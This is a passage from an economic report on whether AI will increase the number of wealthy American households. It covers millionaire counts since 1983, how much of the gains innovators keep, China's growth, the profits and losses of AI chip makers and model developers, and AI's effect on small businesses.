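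| Year | Households above $1m | Share of all households | Above $5m | Above $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 2.4 million | 2.9% | 247,000 | 67,000 |
| 1995 | 3.0 million | 3.0% | 474,000 | 190,000 |
| 1998 | 4.8 million | 4.7% | 756,000 | 239,000 |
| 2001 | 5.9 million | 5.5% | 1,068,000 | 338,000 |
| 2004 | 6.5 million | 5.8% | 1,120,000 | 345,000 |
| 2007 | 7.3 million | 6.3% | 1,467,000 | 464,000 |
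| 2010 | 7.9 million | 6.7% | 1,074,000 | 352,000 |
| 2016 | 9.1 million | 7.3% | 1,851,000 | 636,000 |
| 2019 | 9.3 million | 7.2% | 1,820,000 | 693,000 |

The rise looks even bigger without the inflation adjustment. Quartz's *There are almost 10 million millionaires in the US now* counts nearly 15 million households with a million 2016 dollars. The rise has continued since Wolff's last survey. Interpolating in the Fed's 2025 figures gives about 16 million households above his $1 million line, or nearly one in eight, though the Fed counts cars as wealth and Wolff doesn't.

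The number of households grew by half between 1983 and 2016, but that explains less than a fifth of the increase in millionaire households. If the share of millionaires had stayed at 2.9%, the country would have had 3.6 million such households in 2016, 1.2 million more than in 1983. The actual increase was 6.7 million.

The rest of the increase came from growth in wealth, which was fastest at the top. Average net worth rose by 128% after inflation between 1983 and 2019. If every household's wealth had grown by that much, about 1.2 million households would have had more than $5 million in 2019, and about 460,000 would have had more than $10 million. Wolff's counts are about 50% higher at both levels. Median net worth rose by only 23%, and the top 1% received 42% of the total gain in wealth.

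Part of the growth also reflects an older population, since people accumulate wealth as they age. Older households have also pulled ahead of younger ones. Households headed by someone aged 75 or over had about 5% more wealth than the average household in 1983 and about 50% more in 2022, according to NBER's *Shifting Wealth of US Age Groups*. Those headed by someone under 35 had about 27% of the average in 1989 and about 15% in 2022. Wolff (2025), in *The Extraordinary Rise in the Wealth of Older American Households*, attributes a substantial part of the oldest households' relative gain to stocks.

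### Did the money come from shares or homes?

Who gained depends on which years one looks at. Wolff reports households' average net worth and the assets that make it up, so one can calculate how much each kind of asset added to the average. The figures below include new savings as well as price rises, and stocks include those held in retirement accounts.

| Part of the rise in average net worth | 1989–2001 | 2001–2007 | 1983–2019 |
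|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 61% | −20% | 36% |
| Home equity | 13% | 44% | 15% |
| Private businesses | 18% | 44% | 24% |
| Everything else | 7% | 33% | 25% |

The internet boom mainly raised share prices, which more than doubled after inflation between 1989 and 2001, while the typical house cost about the same at the end as at the beginning. Average household wealth rose by $180,000 in 2019 dollars. Price gains and other returns alone would have raised it by about $252,000, so households as a group spent some of their gains.

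The 1990s boom reached further than most because so many people bought stock for the first time. The proportion of households owning any stock rose from 32% in 1989 to 52% in 2001, mostly through retirement accounts. Over the same period, the top 1%'s share of wealth fell slightly, from 35.2% to 33.4%. The next 4% of households, the kinds of families who became millionaires through a 401(k), gained most, with their share rising from 22.8% to 25.8%.

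Wages contributed little to the rise in household wealth. Median household income rose by about 6% after inflation over those twelve years, while average net worth rose by 49%. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) compares the recent American record with Britain's.

House prices rose by 19% from 2001 to 2007, while share prices rose by only 6%. Families in the middle of the distribution did well because most had borrowed to buy their homes. If a family owns a $200,000 house with a $100,000 mortgage, a 19% rise in the price adds 38% to its equity.

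### What the crashes undid

Share prices peaked in 2000 and then fell for more than two years, but Wolff finds that the number of millionaires rose between the 1998 and 2001 surveys and again by 2004. No survey was taken at the peak, so the counts probably miss some people who became millionaires in 1999 and were no longer millionaires by 2001. Rising house prices also made up for some of the losses.

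The crash did slow growth at higher levels. Between 2001 and 2004 the number of households above $5 million rose by 5%, no faster than the total number of households, and the number above $10 million rose by 2%.

The internet boom's longer effect was on who owned shares. In the middle three-fifths of households, the proportion owning any shares fell from 51% in 2001 to 41% in 2010, after a second crash. Many of these families had bought during the boom and sold after the fall, so they missed much of the recovery. The top tenth of households owned 81% of all shares in 1989 and 77% in 2001, but 85% by 2019, leaving ownership more concentrated than before the boom.

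The crash of 2007 to 2010 did more damage because it hit housing. Median net worth fell by 44% and average net worth by 16%. Mortgages now magnified the losses of the middle class, whose net worth fell by about 10% a year, compared with 6% for the top 1%. The number of households above $5 million fell by 27%. Wolff's count of households above $1 million rose by 9% over the same three years and then fell by 10% as prices recovered. This implausible pattern is probably noise in the survey.

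Millionaire counts can fall quickly in ordinary years too. The number of dollar millionaires worldwide dropped from 62.9 million to 59.4 million in 2022, according to UBS estimates reported by Fortune (2023). A large increase during an AI boom would therefore be weak evidence of how many households will still be wealthy five years after the boom.

### Innovators keep very little of the benefit

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices. During the internet boom, many investors had assumed that the companies behind a technology would keep most of its benefits.

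He counted only the profits that innovation earns above a normal return on the money invested, which economists call Schumpeterian profits. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and competition keeps its price at $100. An inventor finds a way to make it for $90. If she can keep 7% of the saving, she sells it for $90.70, which earns her an extra 70 cents on each one and saves her customers $9.30.

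Her 70 cents then shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the method or find a better one. Nordhaus assumed it shrinks by 20% a year, based on how long firms keep paying to renew their patents. The cost saving itself continues forever, but her share of it falls from 7% at first to 5.7% after a year, 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten.

The share of the total benefit that she captures is therefore

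share = a × (r − g) / (r − g + e),

where a is the share she keeps at first, e is the speed at which it erodes, r is the rate at which investors discount future money and g is the growth rate of the economy. With a = 7%, e = 20%, r = 10% and g = 3%, the formula gives 1.8%. Nordhaus's eight estimates of the starting share average about 8%, which gives almost exactly his 2.2%. His full set of estimates runs from 1.3% to 3.3%.

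Nordhaus inferred innovators' starting share from past profits and productivity. If innovators kept a lot, profit margins should have jumped whenever productivity grew quickly, but they rose only slightly. This method can't estimate the starting share and the speed of erosion together. Slower erosion would mean a lower starting share, so the final figure changes less than either of them. Nordhaus also averaged across very different industries. Drug companies keep much more of the value they create, while farmers have had fast productivity growth and little extra profit.

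Innovators could make a lot of money from even a small share of AI's benefits. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, AI raises American GDP by 8.3% in 2030, or about $2.5 trillion a year. If that benefit grew with the economy forever, it would be worth about $36 trillion today at Nordhaus's rates, and innovators' 2.2% share would be worth roughly $800 billion. That would be enough to give sixteen founders $50 billion each, or to give 80,000 households $10 million each, adding 4% to the two million households that already have that much.

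The other $35 trillion would go to customers and workers. Lower prices make families better off, but they add to a family's net worth only if it saves the difference. So technology could improve nearly everyone's life without changing the number of wealthy households much.

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the internet boom. He imagined an industry that made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and suddenly began raising its productivity by 15% a year. If its firms could keep 90% of the gain, their shares would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7%, their shares would rise by about $410 billion. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports that he suggested part of the bubble may have come from investors overestimating how much firms could keep.

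The 2.2% figure leaves out the ordinary return on investment, which is most of what shareholders earn. It also leaves out what companies pay the people who have the ideas, because salaries and bonuses count as costs.

### Why shareholders miss part of the gains

Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) argue in *Left Behind* that someone who owns every share on the stock market would still miss part of the benefit of new technology. A person with a valuable idea can demand a large part of its value, as a founder's stake or a pay package, and investors cannot buy a share today in the ideas that an unknown student will have in ten years.

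Every household in the model has a small chance of having such an idea. When technology advances, shareholders pay the lucky households for their ideas, and they pay more for better technology. For example, suppose 1,000 households have $1 million each and total wealth grows by 4%. Five innovators receive 5% of the new total, and all 1,000 households share the rest equally. The innovators end up with about $11.4 million each. The other 995 households have $988,000 each, less than they started with, although average wealth has risen.

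The size of the loss depends on the kind of technology. Some advances, such as better ways of organising work, make existing equipment more productive, and in the model they raise share prices. Others come only in new equipment, and they make old equipment less valuable because new projects compete with old ones for workers and push up wages. In the model, such an advance lowers the total value of the stock market at first. Companies with many new projects gain, while those with large investments in old technology lose.

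Some evidence supports the model. Kogan and colleagues valued each new patent by how much its owner's share price moved when it was granted. When new patents were worth more, companies invested more, the market as a whole did worse, and income and wealth inequality rose. But these are correlations, and the measure misses unpatented inventions and private companies, where many of the most valuable new ideas now appear.

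### Innovation outside the stock market

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, used listed companies' patents to estimate how a patent's value depends on features such as how often later patents cite it and how many claims it makes. They then used the results to value private companies' patents and subtracted research spending. By their estimate, private firms' share of the value that American companies created through innovation rose from 16.5% in 1979 to 38.9% in 2015.

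Private firms' share of the number of patents stayed at about 30%, so the change came from more valuable patents. Most of it happened between 1985 and 1995. The starting year makes the trend look slightly larger, because private firms had 23.5% in 1975.

Their model of wealth gives everyone the return on listed shares but lets only the top 1% invest in innovative private firms. The extra return for the top 1% is

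extra return = (1 − t) × q × v / s,

where t is the tax rate on capital gains, q is private firms' share of innovation value, v is total innovation value as a percentage of all household wealth and s is the top 1%'s share of wealth. The extra money divided among fewer dollars of wealth gives each dollar a higher return. After tax, private innovation has recently added about 1% a year to total wealth. If the top 1% own about a third of all wealth and receive all of that gain, their wealth grows about three percentage points a year faster than other people's.

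The researchers set the model to match the top 1%'s share of wealth in 1979, then fed in the changes in innovation, taxes and growth that followed.

| Simulation | Top 1%'s share in 1979 | Top 1%'s share in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual figures | 23.2% | 35.8% |
| Only the top 1% can invest in private innovation | 23.2% | 32.0% |
| Same, but private firms' share stays at its 1979 level | 23.2% | 27.3% |
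| The top 5% can invest | 23.2% | 30.2% |
| The top 10% can invest | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Everyone earns the same return | 23.2% | 24.2% |

Exclusive access accounts for 8.8 points, or about 70%, of the 12.6-point rise in the top 1%'s share. The model accounts for about half of the rise if the top 10% can invest, and only about a third if private firms' share of innovation value stays at its 1979 level. An innovation boom adds more to concentration when private firms contribute more to innovation.

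The 70% is probably too high. In the Fed's surveys the top 1% own a little more than half of private business equity, not all of it, and the top 5% own over 80%. The simulation that gives the top 5% access is closer to this ownership pattern and explains 56% of the rise. Pension funds and university endowments also invest in start-ups, and employees hold stock options, so some of the gain goes to people outside the top 1%. The estimate also depends on private patents being worth as much as similar patents owned by listed companies.

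This process adds few wealthy households. Families in the top 1% already have far more than $5 million, so extra returns only make them richer. The newly wealthy are the founders and early employees, who are few. When a company lists its shares early, ordinary savers can share in the growth that follows, as they could with Amazon, which went public in 1997, three years after it was founded.

### China after 1978

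China is the closest thing to a test of very fast growth. After it began market reforms in 1978, its economy grew by nearly 10% a year for more than three decades. Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman studied the results in *Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China, 1978–2015* (2019).

In China, the richest tenth's share of income rose from 27% to 41%, and the poorest half's share fell from 27% to 15%. Average income per adult rose about ninefold, so the poorest half's income still grew about fivefold. In the United States, the poorest half's income hardly grew in the same period.

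Wealth in China became more concentrated than income. The top tenth owned about 40% of private wealth in 1995 and 67% in 2015, close to the American figure, and their share has changed little since. At the same time, the number of dollar millionaires rose from fewer than 100,000 in 2000 to about six million in the early 2020s, according to Credit Suisse and later UBS.

In China, private owners gained as the state's share of the country's wealth fell from about 70% in 1978 to about 30% in 2015. City families bought their flats from state employers in the 1990s, often far below market value, and prices then rose for two decades. A clerk with a flat in central Beijing could become a millionaire without starting a business. Villagers got no such windfall because they could not freely sell their land.

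China therefore matches the middle case, in which the number of wealthy households and the top's share of wealth rise together. It also shows that who owns assets at the start of a boom matters as much as growth. Chinese home prices have fallen sharply since 2021, so families whose wealth was mostly in a flat have lost much of what they gained in the boom.

### How AI may be different

China grew so fast because it was poor and could adopt existing technology, and its state had a huge stock of property to pass on. The United States has neither advantage, so if AI produced Chinese growth rates there, the gains would go first to people who already own companies.

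Far more people own shares now than in any boom before the 1990s. In 1892 a family that used kerosene had almost no way to own part of Standard Oil, while today more than half of American families own some shares, mostly in retirement accounts. But most of them own very little. In 2019 only 24% had more than about $42,000 worth, and even if share prices tripled, that amount would not make a family wealthy.

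AI could also change who owns new ideas. In the model of Kogan and colleagues, shareholders lose out because future ideas belong to people whom nobody can invest in yet. If AI systems produced the ideas, whoever owned the systems would own the ideas. Investors could then buy a share of future inventions by buying stock in AI companies, and anyone with an index fund would benefit if those companies were listed. People who hope to get rich from a good idea would be worse off because they would be competing with machines. Whether the companies could keep the profits would depend on how quickly rivals copied them, and AI profits may erode faster than Nordhaus's 20% a year.

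The British case is the least reassuring. Wages eventually caught up because the owners' investment in new mills and railways raised demand for workers. If AI can do the work that new investment creates, wages might not catch up.

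## Will AI companies keep the gains or pass them on to customers?

So far Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, has made enormous profits, while the companies that develop the best-known models have mostly lost money. Those companies' customers have benefited because competition keeps pushing prices down. Investors are still paying for shares in AI developers as if the developers will eventually keep a large part of the gains.

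### Where a dollar spent on AI goes

According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $34.5 billion, more than half of it on computing. It therefore spent about $1.04 for each dollar it received.

Much of that money goes to cloud companies, which rent out the computers in their data centres. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud division alone (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The cloud companies then buy chips. Nvidia keeps about 67 cents of each dollar it receives as operating profit, after spending about 25 cents on making the chips and 8 cents on research and other running costs, judging by its published results for the quarter ending October 25, 2026.

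If half of Anthropic's spending on computing ended up at Nvidia, Nvidia would make about 17 cents of operating profit on the law firm's dollar, while Anthropic lost 4 cents. Nvidia's true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic also uses chips that Google and Amazon design.

| Stage | Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67 cents profit |
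| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, 2025 | $128.7 billion | $45.6 billion profit | 35 cents profit |
| Models | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | 3 cents loss |
| Models | OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss | $1.09 loss |

The cloud row includes a lot of ordinary business, such as hosting websites, and the big cloud companies don't publish a separate profit for AI. OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure that leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

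Nvidia's operating profit for the quarter was almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so sales of AI models are far too small to pay for the chips. Chip buyers are using profits from their other businesses, borrowed money and investors' capital. Part of Nvidia's profit is therefore a transfer from people betting on AI to existing Nvidia shareholders.

Accounting also makes the whole chain look more profitable than it is. If a cloud company buys a $100 chip that it expects to last five years, Nvidia records the sale and its profit immediately, but the cloud company spreads the cost over the five years, at $5 a quarter.

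Nvidia may not keep such high margins. More than half of its data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion, comes from the largest cloud companies, known as "hyperscalers", according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Buyers that large can bargain for lower prices, and several design their own chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. That would still be unusually high for a hardware company.

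### The companies that make and use the models

Anthropic is close to breaking even. It blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long-term contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding donation matching and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

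The company has made spending commitments that depend on rapid growth. MarketWatch reports that the company must pay $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If a price war stopped its sales from growing, it would still owe the money.

OpenAI is much further from a profit, although it is improving. Its revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, and its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. A leaked audited statement for 2025 showed revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to the newsletter writer capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main computing supplier, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received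 from all its customers.

Less is known about firms that build products on top of other companies' models, because few of them publish accounts. They often charge a flat monthly fee but pay for every use, so heavy use reduces their profit. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2023 Microsoft was losing an average of more than $20 a month on each user of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that cost $10 a month. These firms also compete with their own suppliers, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding assistants too.

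Evidence on whether businesses gain from using AI is mixed. In TechNewsWorld's *Experts Warn AI Could Deepen Income Inequality*, Brennan Kolar, the founder of a website that compares accountancy courses, cites a February 2026 study in which 90% of companies had yet to report measurable productivity gains. But Rijo reports that Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then (a "net revenue retention" of about 900%). Some may be spending more because their rivals are, but a ninefold increase is hard to explain if most of them get nothing for the money.

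Investors expect the model developers to become far more profitable. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic 2026), which values the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At 20 times annual profit, that valuation would require $75 billion of profit a year, more than Anthropic's present annual revenue. The valuation is also nearly twice the $800 billion that all American innovators together would keep from an AI boom that added 8.3% to GDP, if they kept only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the benefit. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic sells worldwide and its price includes an ordinary return on the money already invested. Still, buyers at $83 are betting that AI developers will keep a larger share of the benefit than most past inventors did, as holders of drug patents do.

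### Why a few firms might dominate

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra give the fullest case for that bet in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), although they are concerned with competition policy rather than share prices. They describe today's market as fiercely competitive but argue that the costs of developing AI could make it more concentrated.

Training a model is expensive, and the developer pays for it once, however many customers it has. Suppose training costs $5 billion and answering customers costs $1 per million tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word). A developer that sells ten billion batches of a million tokens has to charge $1.50 per batch to break even, while one that sells a tenth as many has to charge $6. The smaller developer can't match its rival's price without losing money, and if it leaves the market, the remaining developer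 can charge more.

High fixed costs don't guarantee a profit, though. If two developers of the same size compete for customers, each can gain by undercutting the other whenever the price is above $1, and at $1 neither recovers its $5 billion. OpenAI's losses are to be expected in such competition. The concentration argument applies later, when some of the developers have run out of money.

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A general model can write code, answer customer complaints and translate contracts, so a developer that has paid to train it for one market can enter another at little extra cost. A specialist that serves only one market has to recover its whole training cost there.

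Data can reinforce an early lead. Users reveal where a model fails, which helps the developer improve it, and a better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could "tip", with one firm getting so far ahead that this loop keeps others from catching up. They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of the supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business, develops its own models and sells computing to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's.

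AI may also speed up AI research. Barr suggested in his July speech that this could give the industry's leaders an advantage without precedent in computing. Anthropic's securities filing gives this idea some support. In early November the company said it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expects from future models.

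Faster research could widen the gap in quality between firms' models even if rivals stay the same number of months behind. If a rival is always six months behind the leader and AI doubles the speed of progress, those six months contain as much improvement as a year did before, so customers have a stronger reason to pay for the leading model. But rivals can also buy access to the leader's models and use them for research. The advantage is greatest for a developer that keeps its best model to itself for a while.

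### Why prices keep falling

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that a million tokens from a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT cost $20 at the end of 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. The price fell about 19-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

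The price of the best available model has fallen much less. OpenAI's list prices for its main model show this.

| Model and launch date | Per million tokens the model reads | Per million tokens it writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |

Newer models also write far more tokens per answer because they reason at length before replying, so the cost of finishing a task has fallen less than the price per token. Dina reports that OpenAI grew in the third quarter of 2026 partly by cutting prices aggressively.

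Anthropic's accounts show that customers who want the newest models get only a small part of this price decline. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue, according to Nolan. Without them its revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so prices fell by roughly 3.4% in a quarter, or 13% a year. That is quite fast for most industries but very slow compared with a 19-fold fall. Most of Anthropic's customers would evidently rather pay a similar price for a better model than pay almost nothing for last year's, and as long as they do, the leading developers have some power over prices.

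Open-weight models limit AI companies' power to charge high prices. Their developers publish the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying for a licence. The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. A closed developer can therefore charge a high price only for what its model can do that open models can't, and open models keep catching up.

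Suppose a leading developer initially keeps half of the benefit from a new model, but loses 86% of that share within a year as rivals copy it. By Nordhaus's formula, with his other assumptions unchanged, the developer ends up with about 1.7% of the total benefit. To keep much more than earlier innovators did, developers need a lasting lead or a steady supply of new abilities that people will pay for.

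Training open-weight models costs money too, and someone has to pay for it and then give the models away. Nvidia has a motive because it sells chips that people use to run them. It publishes its own open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

No company appears to have locked in a dominant position in the AI market so far. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was roughly $3.5 billion, about two and a half times Anthropic's. Anthropic passed it in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue was about 70% higher by the third, although Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some. OpenAI's business sales doubled that quarter, 金融界 reports. Customers can usually switch models without much trouble, but switching will probably get harder as companies give AI agents access to their files and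 build their procedures around one supplier.

Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks fears of an AI oligopoly are far-fetched. He argues that AI companies will sell a tool to carmakers, hotels and insurers, and will have to compete for their business. Kolar, also quoted in TechNewsWorld, argues in effect that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia already collect most of the money and that most smaller firms can't do without them. Atkinson's argument holds as long as AI remains a tool. It is weaker if one model can do the whole job of an insurance broker, because the developer could then sell insurance advice itself and would have no reason to leave the profit to its customers.

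### What users gain beyond what they pay

Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 gains $30, which economists call consumer surplus. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month, and the average answer among users was $98. They then multiplied that by 82 million regular users and twelve months.

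The main providers received about $7 billion from American customers that year or, by this estimate, about 7 cents of every dollar of benefit, before costs. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

These figures could be too high for several reasons. People tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few enthusiasts' very high answers can raise the average. People who imagine a month without AI may also exaggerate how badly they would cope, because they might not think of using search engines or asking colleagues. But the figures could also be too low, because they leave out the gains to businesses, which buy most of Anthropic's output, and to customers who get cheaper or better products from firms that use AI. The figures also don't subtract losses to people whose work AI replaces,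 such as illustrators.

A gain of $172 billion is about $1,260 a year for each American household. None of it appears in the Fed's wealth survey, because a family that gets good free tutoring for its children owns nothing new. GDP largely misses it too, because it counts a free service at the price people pay. Even families that set aside the money AI saves them would build wealth slowly. A couple who stopped paying $500 a year for tax advice and invested that money at 5% would have about $24,000 after 25 years.

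If AI companies kept the same $172 billion a year as profit, their shares would be worth $3.4 trillion more at 20 times profit. If Americans owned all of those shares and every fortune rose in proportion, household wealth would rise by 2%, and by the Pareto formula about 60,000 more households would have over $10 million. If users keep the benefit instead, the number of such households doesn't change. More households therefore become wealthy on paper when most people gain less, so counting millionaires is a bad way to judge whether AI is making people better off.

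### Which kind of market is arriving?

Barr's two scenarios from July differ mainly in who can get good AI. In the cheap-commodity scenario, start-ups and small businesses use the best models and continue to supply many of the economy's new ideas and jobs. In the concentrated scenario, most firms have less access to models that keep improving, so their productivity grows more slowly and they fall further and further behind firms with better access. He added that competition wouldn't reduce inequality by itself, because labour and capital markets also help determine how the gains are divided.

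Barr returned to the subject at Yale on November 12 in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). He said that competition had kept access to AI fairly broad so far and that smaller language models might meet most of some businesses' needs (IANS, *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap*, 2026). "No one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared," he said (quoted in Reuters, *Fed's Barr: US should prepare for 'serious' AI job disruption, widening inequality*, 2026).

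The accounts of late 2026 look like a mixture of the commodity and concentrated scenarios. Models are cheap and plentiful, but one chip company, Nvidia, earns a huge profit. In this mixture, a small business has access to excellent AI, and the gains that don't go to users go to Nvidia's shareholders.

The signs below would help to tell the scenarios apart for model developers.

| Sign | If models become a commodity | If a few developers dominate | Late 2026 |
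|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' profit margins | Stay thin as sales grow | Rise as sales grow | Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% |
| Price of the best models | Keeps falling | Holds steady or rises | OpenAI cut prices sharply, Anthropic's fell about 3% in a quarter |
| Lead over open-weight models | Stays at some months | Lengthens | Some months |
| Largest developer by revenue | Changes often | Stays the same for years | Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter |

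Most of these signs point to competition, but the fall in Anthropic's margin is weaker evidence of it than it looks, because a shortage of computing caused much of the fall. A better test will come when the company replaces its expensive short-term computing with the cheaper long-term capacity it has ordered. If competition is strong, rivals with similar savings will force it to lower its prices, which will benefit its customers. If it can hold its prices, its margin will rise sharply.

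Falling AI prices could be misleading about who keeps the gains if developers stopped selling their best models and used them to compete directly in software, drug discovery or finance. The models on sale would still get cheaper every year, while the developers earned their profits in those industries.

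## Can small businesses and franchises turn AI into wealth for their owners?

AI can make many small businesses and franchises cheaper to run, but lower costs alone will make few owners wealthy. Rivals can buy the same tools, so competition passes most of the savings on to customers. Owners can gain more if they have something competitors can't copy, such as a licence or a good location, or if they use AI to run a much bigger business. Americans are filing far more applications for new firms than before the pandemic, but only a small minority of applicants plan to hire anyone.

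### What AI can do for a small owner

Large companies have departments for marketing, accounts, legal questions and software, while small-business owners do this work themselves, pay outsiders or go without. Owners can now use a chatbot subscription for part of the work in each area. At least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business, according to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026). About 71% of them already had a business, most often in professional services or retail. Marketing and copywriting made up 26% of these owners' activity, messages to customers 11%, and legal and compliance questions 10%. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, and its figures don't measure whether owners who use ChatGPT earn more.

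Barr thinks AI could help people who have a good idea but lack the finance or accounting skills to carry it out. He calls small firms' rapid adoption of AI a strong signal of its value, but says it is too early to know how much it will help.

Suppose AI replaces a plumber's $600-a-month bookkeeper, $900-a-month marketing agency and $2,000 a year of legal work, saving him $20,000 a year. If he keeps all of it and invests it at 5%, he has about $950,000 after 25 years. That would change his retirement, but it is less than a fifth of the $5 million that counts as wealthy here.

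Owners need a larger firm to build a larger fortune. The owner's time limited the growth of many businesses that made people rich before AI, and some owners got past that limit by opening more locations. If software handles scheduling, ordering, payroll and bookkeeping, an owner who could supervise only one location might be able to supervise several.

### Why customers may get most of the saving

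Every other plumber in town can buy the same subscription. If each does 400 jobs a year at $500 a job, the $20,000 saving comes to $50 a job, and competition will push the price towards $450, where they earn about what they did before. The first plumber to use AI well earns more until the rest catch up.

Customers can also use AI instead of paying a small firm. Freelancers are one-person businesses, and those whose work overlapped most with text and image generators lost both jobs and earnings after ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024, summarised in Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). A strong record didn't protect them, and some of the best freelancers were hit especially hard.

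A plumber is in a better position than an illustrator, because AI can write his invoices but can't unblock a drain. His state probably also requires a licence, which slows the arrival of new competitors. Owners have the best chance of keeping some of the gain when AI cuts their overheads but doesn't replace their main service, and those who sell words, images or routine advice have the worst.

### Is AI behind the rise in new businesses?

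Americans filed an average of 495,666 applications a month for new businesses between January 2025 and October 2026, about 70% more than the 2018–2019 average of 292,344 (Duprey 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*). But an application is only a request for a federal tax number. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of November 2026 reports 501,609 applications in October and projects that 27,867 of them (5.6%) will become firms with employees within a year. Only 6.8% of October's applicants said they planned to pay wages.

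AI can't be the only cause of the rise, because business applications first surged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. Duprey thinks AI is the most likely reason there are so many more new owners than new employers, but he also points to low consumer confidence, which may lead people with jobs to look for a second income they can set up cheaply. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), which covers research by the stock exchange company, reports that tax changes pushed some sellers on Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Since early 2025, applications from one-person firms have risen by more than 20%, while applications from firms likely to hire have been roughly flat. Nearly half of the growth in one-person applications came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology, finance and professional services.

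Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared 19 sectors of the American economy using an existing index of how much workers' tasks in each sector overlap with what AI can do. Scores above zero mean more overlap than usual.

| Sector | AI exposure score | Applications a month, October 2022 | Applications a month, March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 18,100 | 19,300 | up 7% |
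| Professional services | 1.71 | 52,600 | 76,700 | up 46% |
| Information | 1.11 | 8,200 | 11,400 | up 38% |
| Health care | 0.59 | 25,100 | 33,100 | up 32% |
| Retail | −0.05 | 69,900 | 77,200 | up 10% |
| Transport and warehousing | −0.95 | 36,100 | 32,400 | down 10% |
| Construction | −1.10 | 42,900 | 46,000 | up 7% |

Each extra point of exposure went with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications, although the relationship is loose, as finance shows. A lasting gap between exposed and other sectors opened in the spring of 2024 and kept widening. Gallacher calls the paper preliminary and can't rule out other causes. For example, exposed sectors also suit working from home, which helped their new firms during the pandemic.

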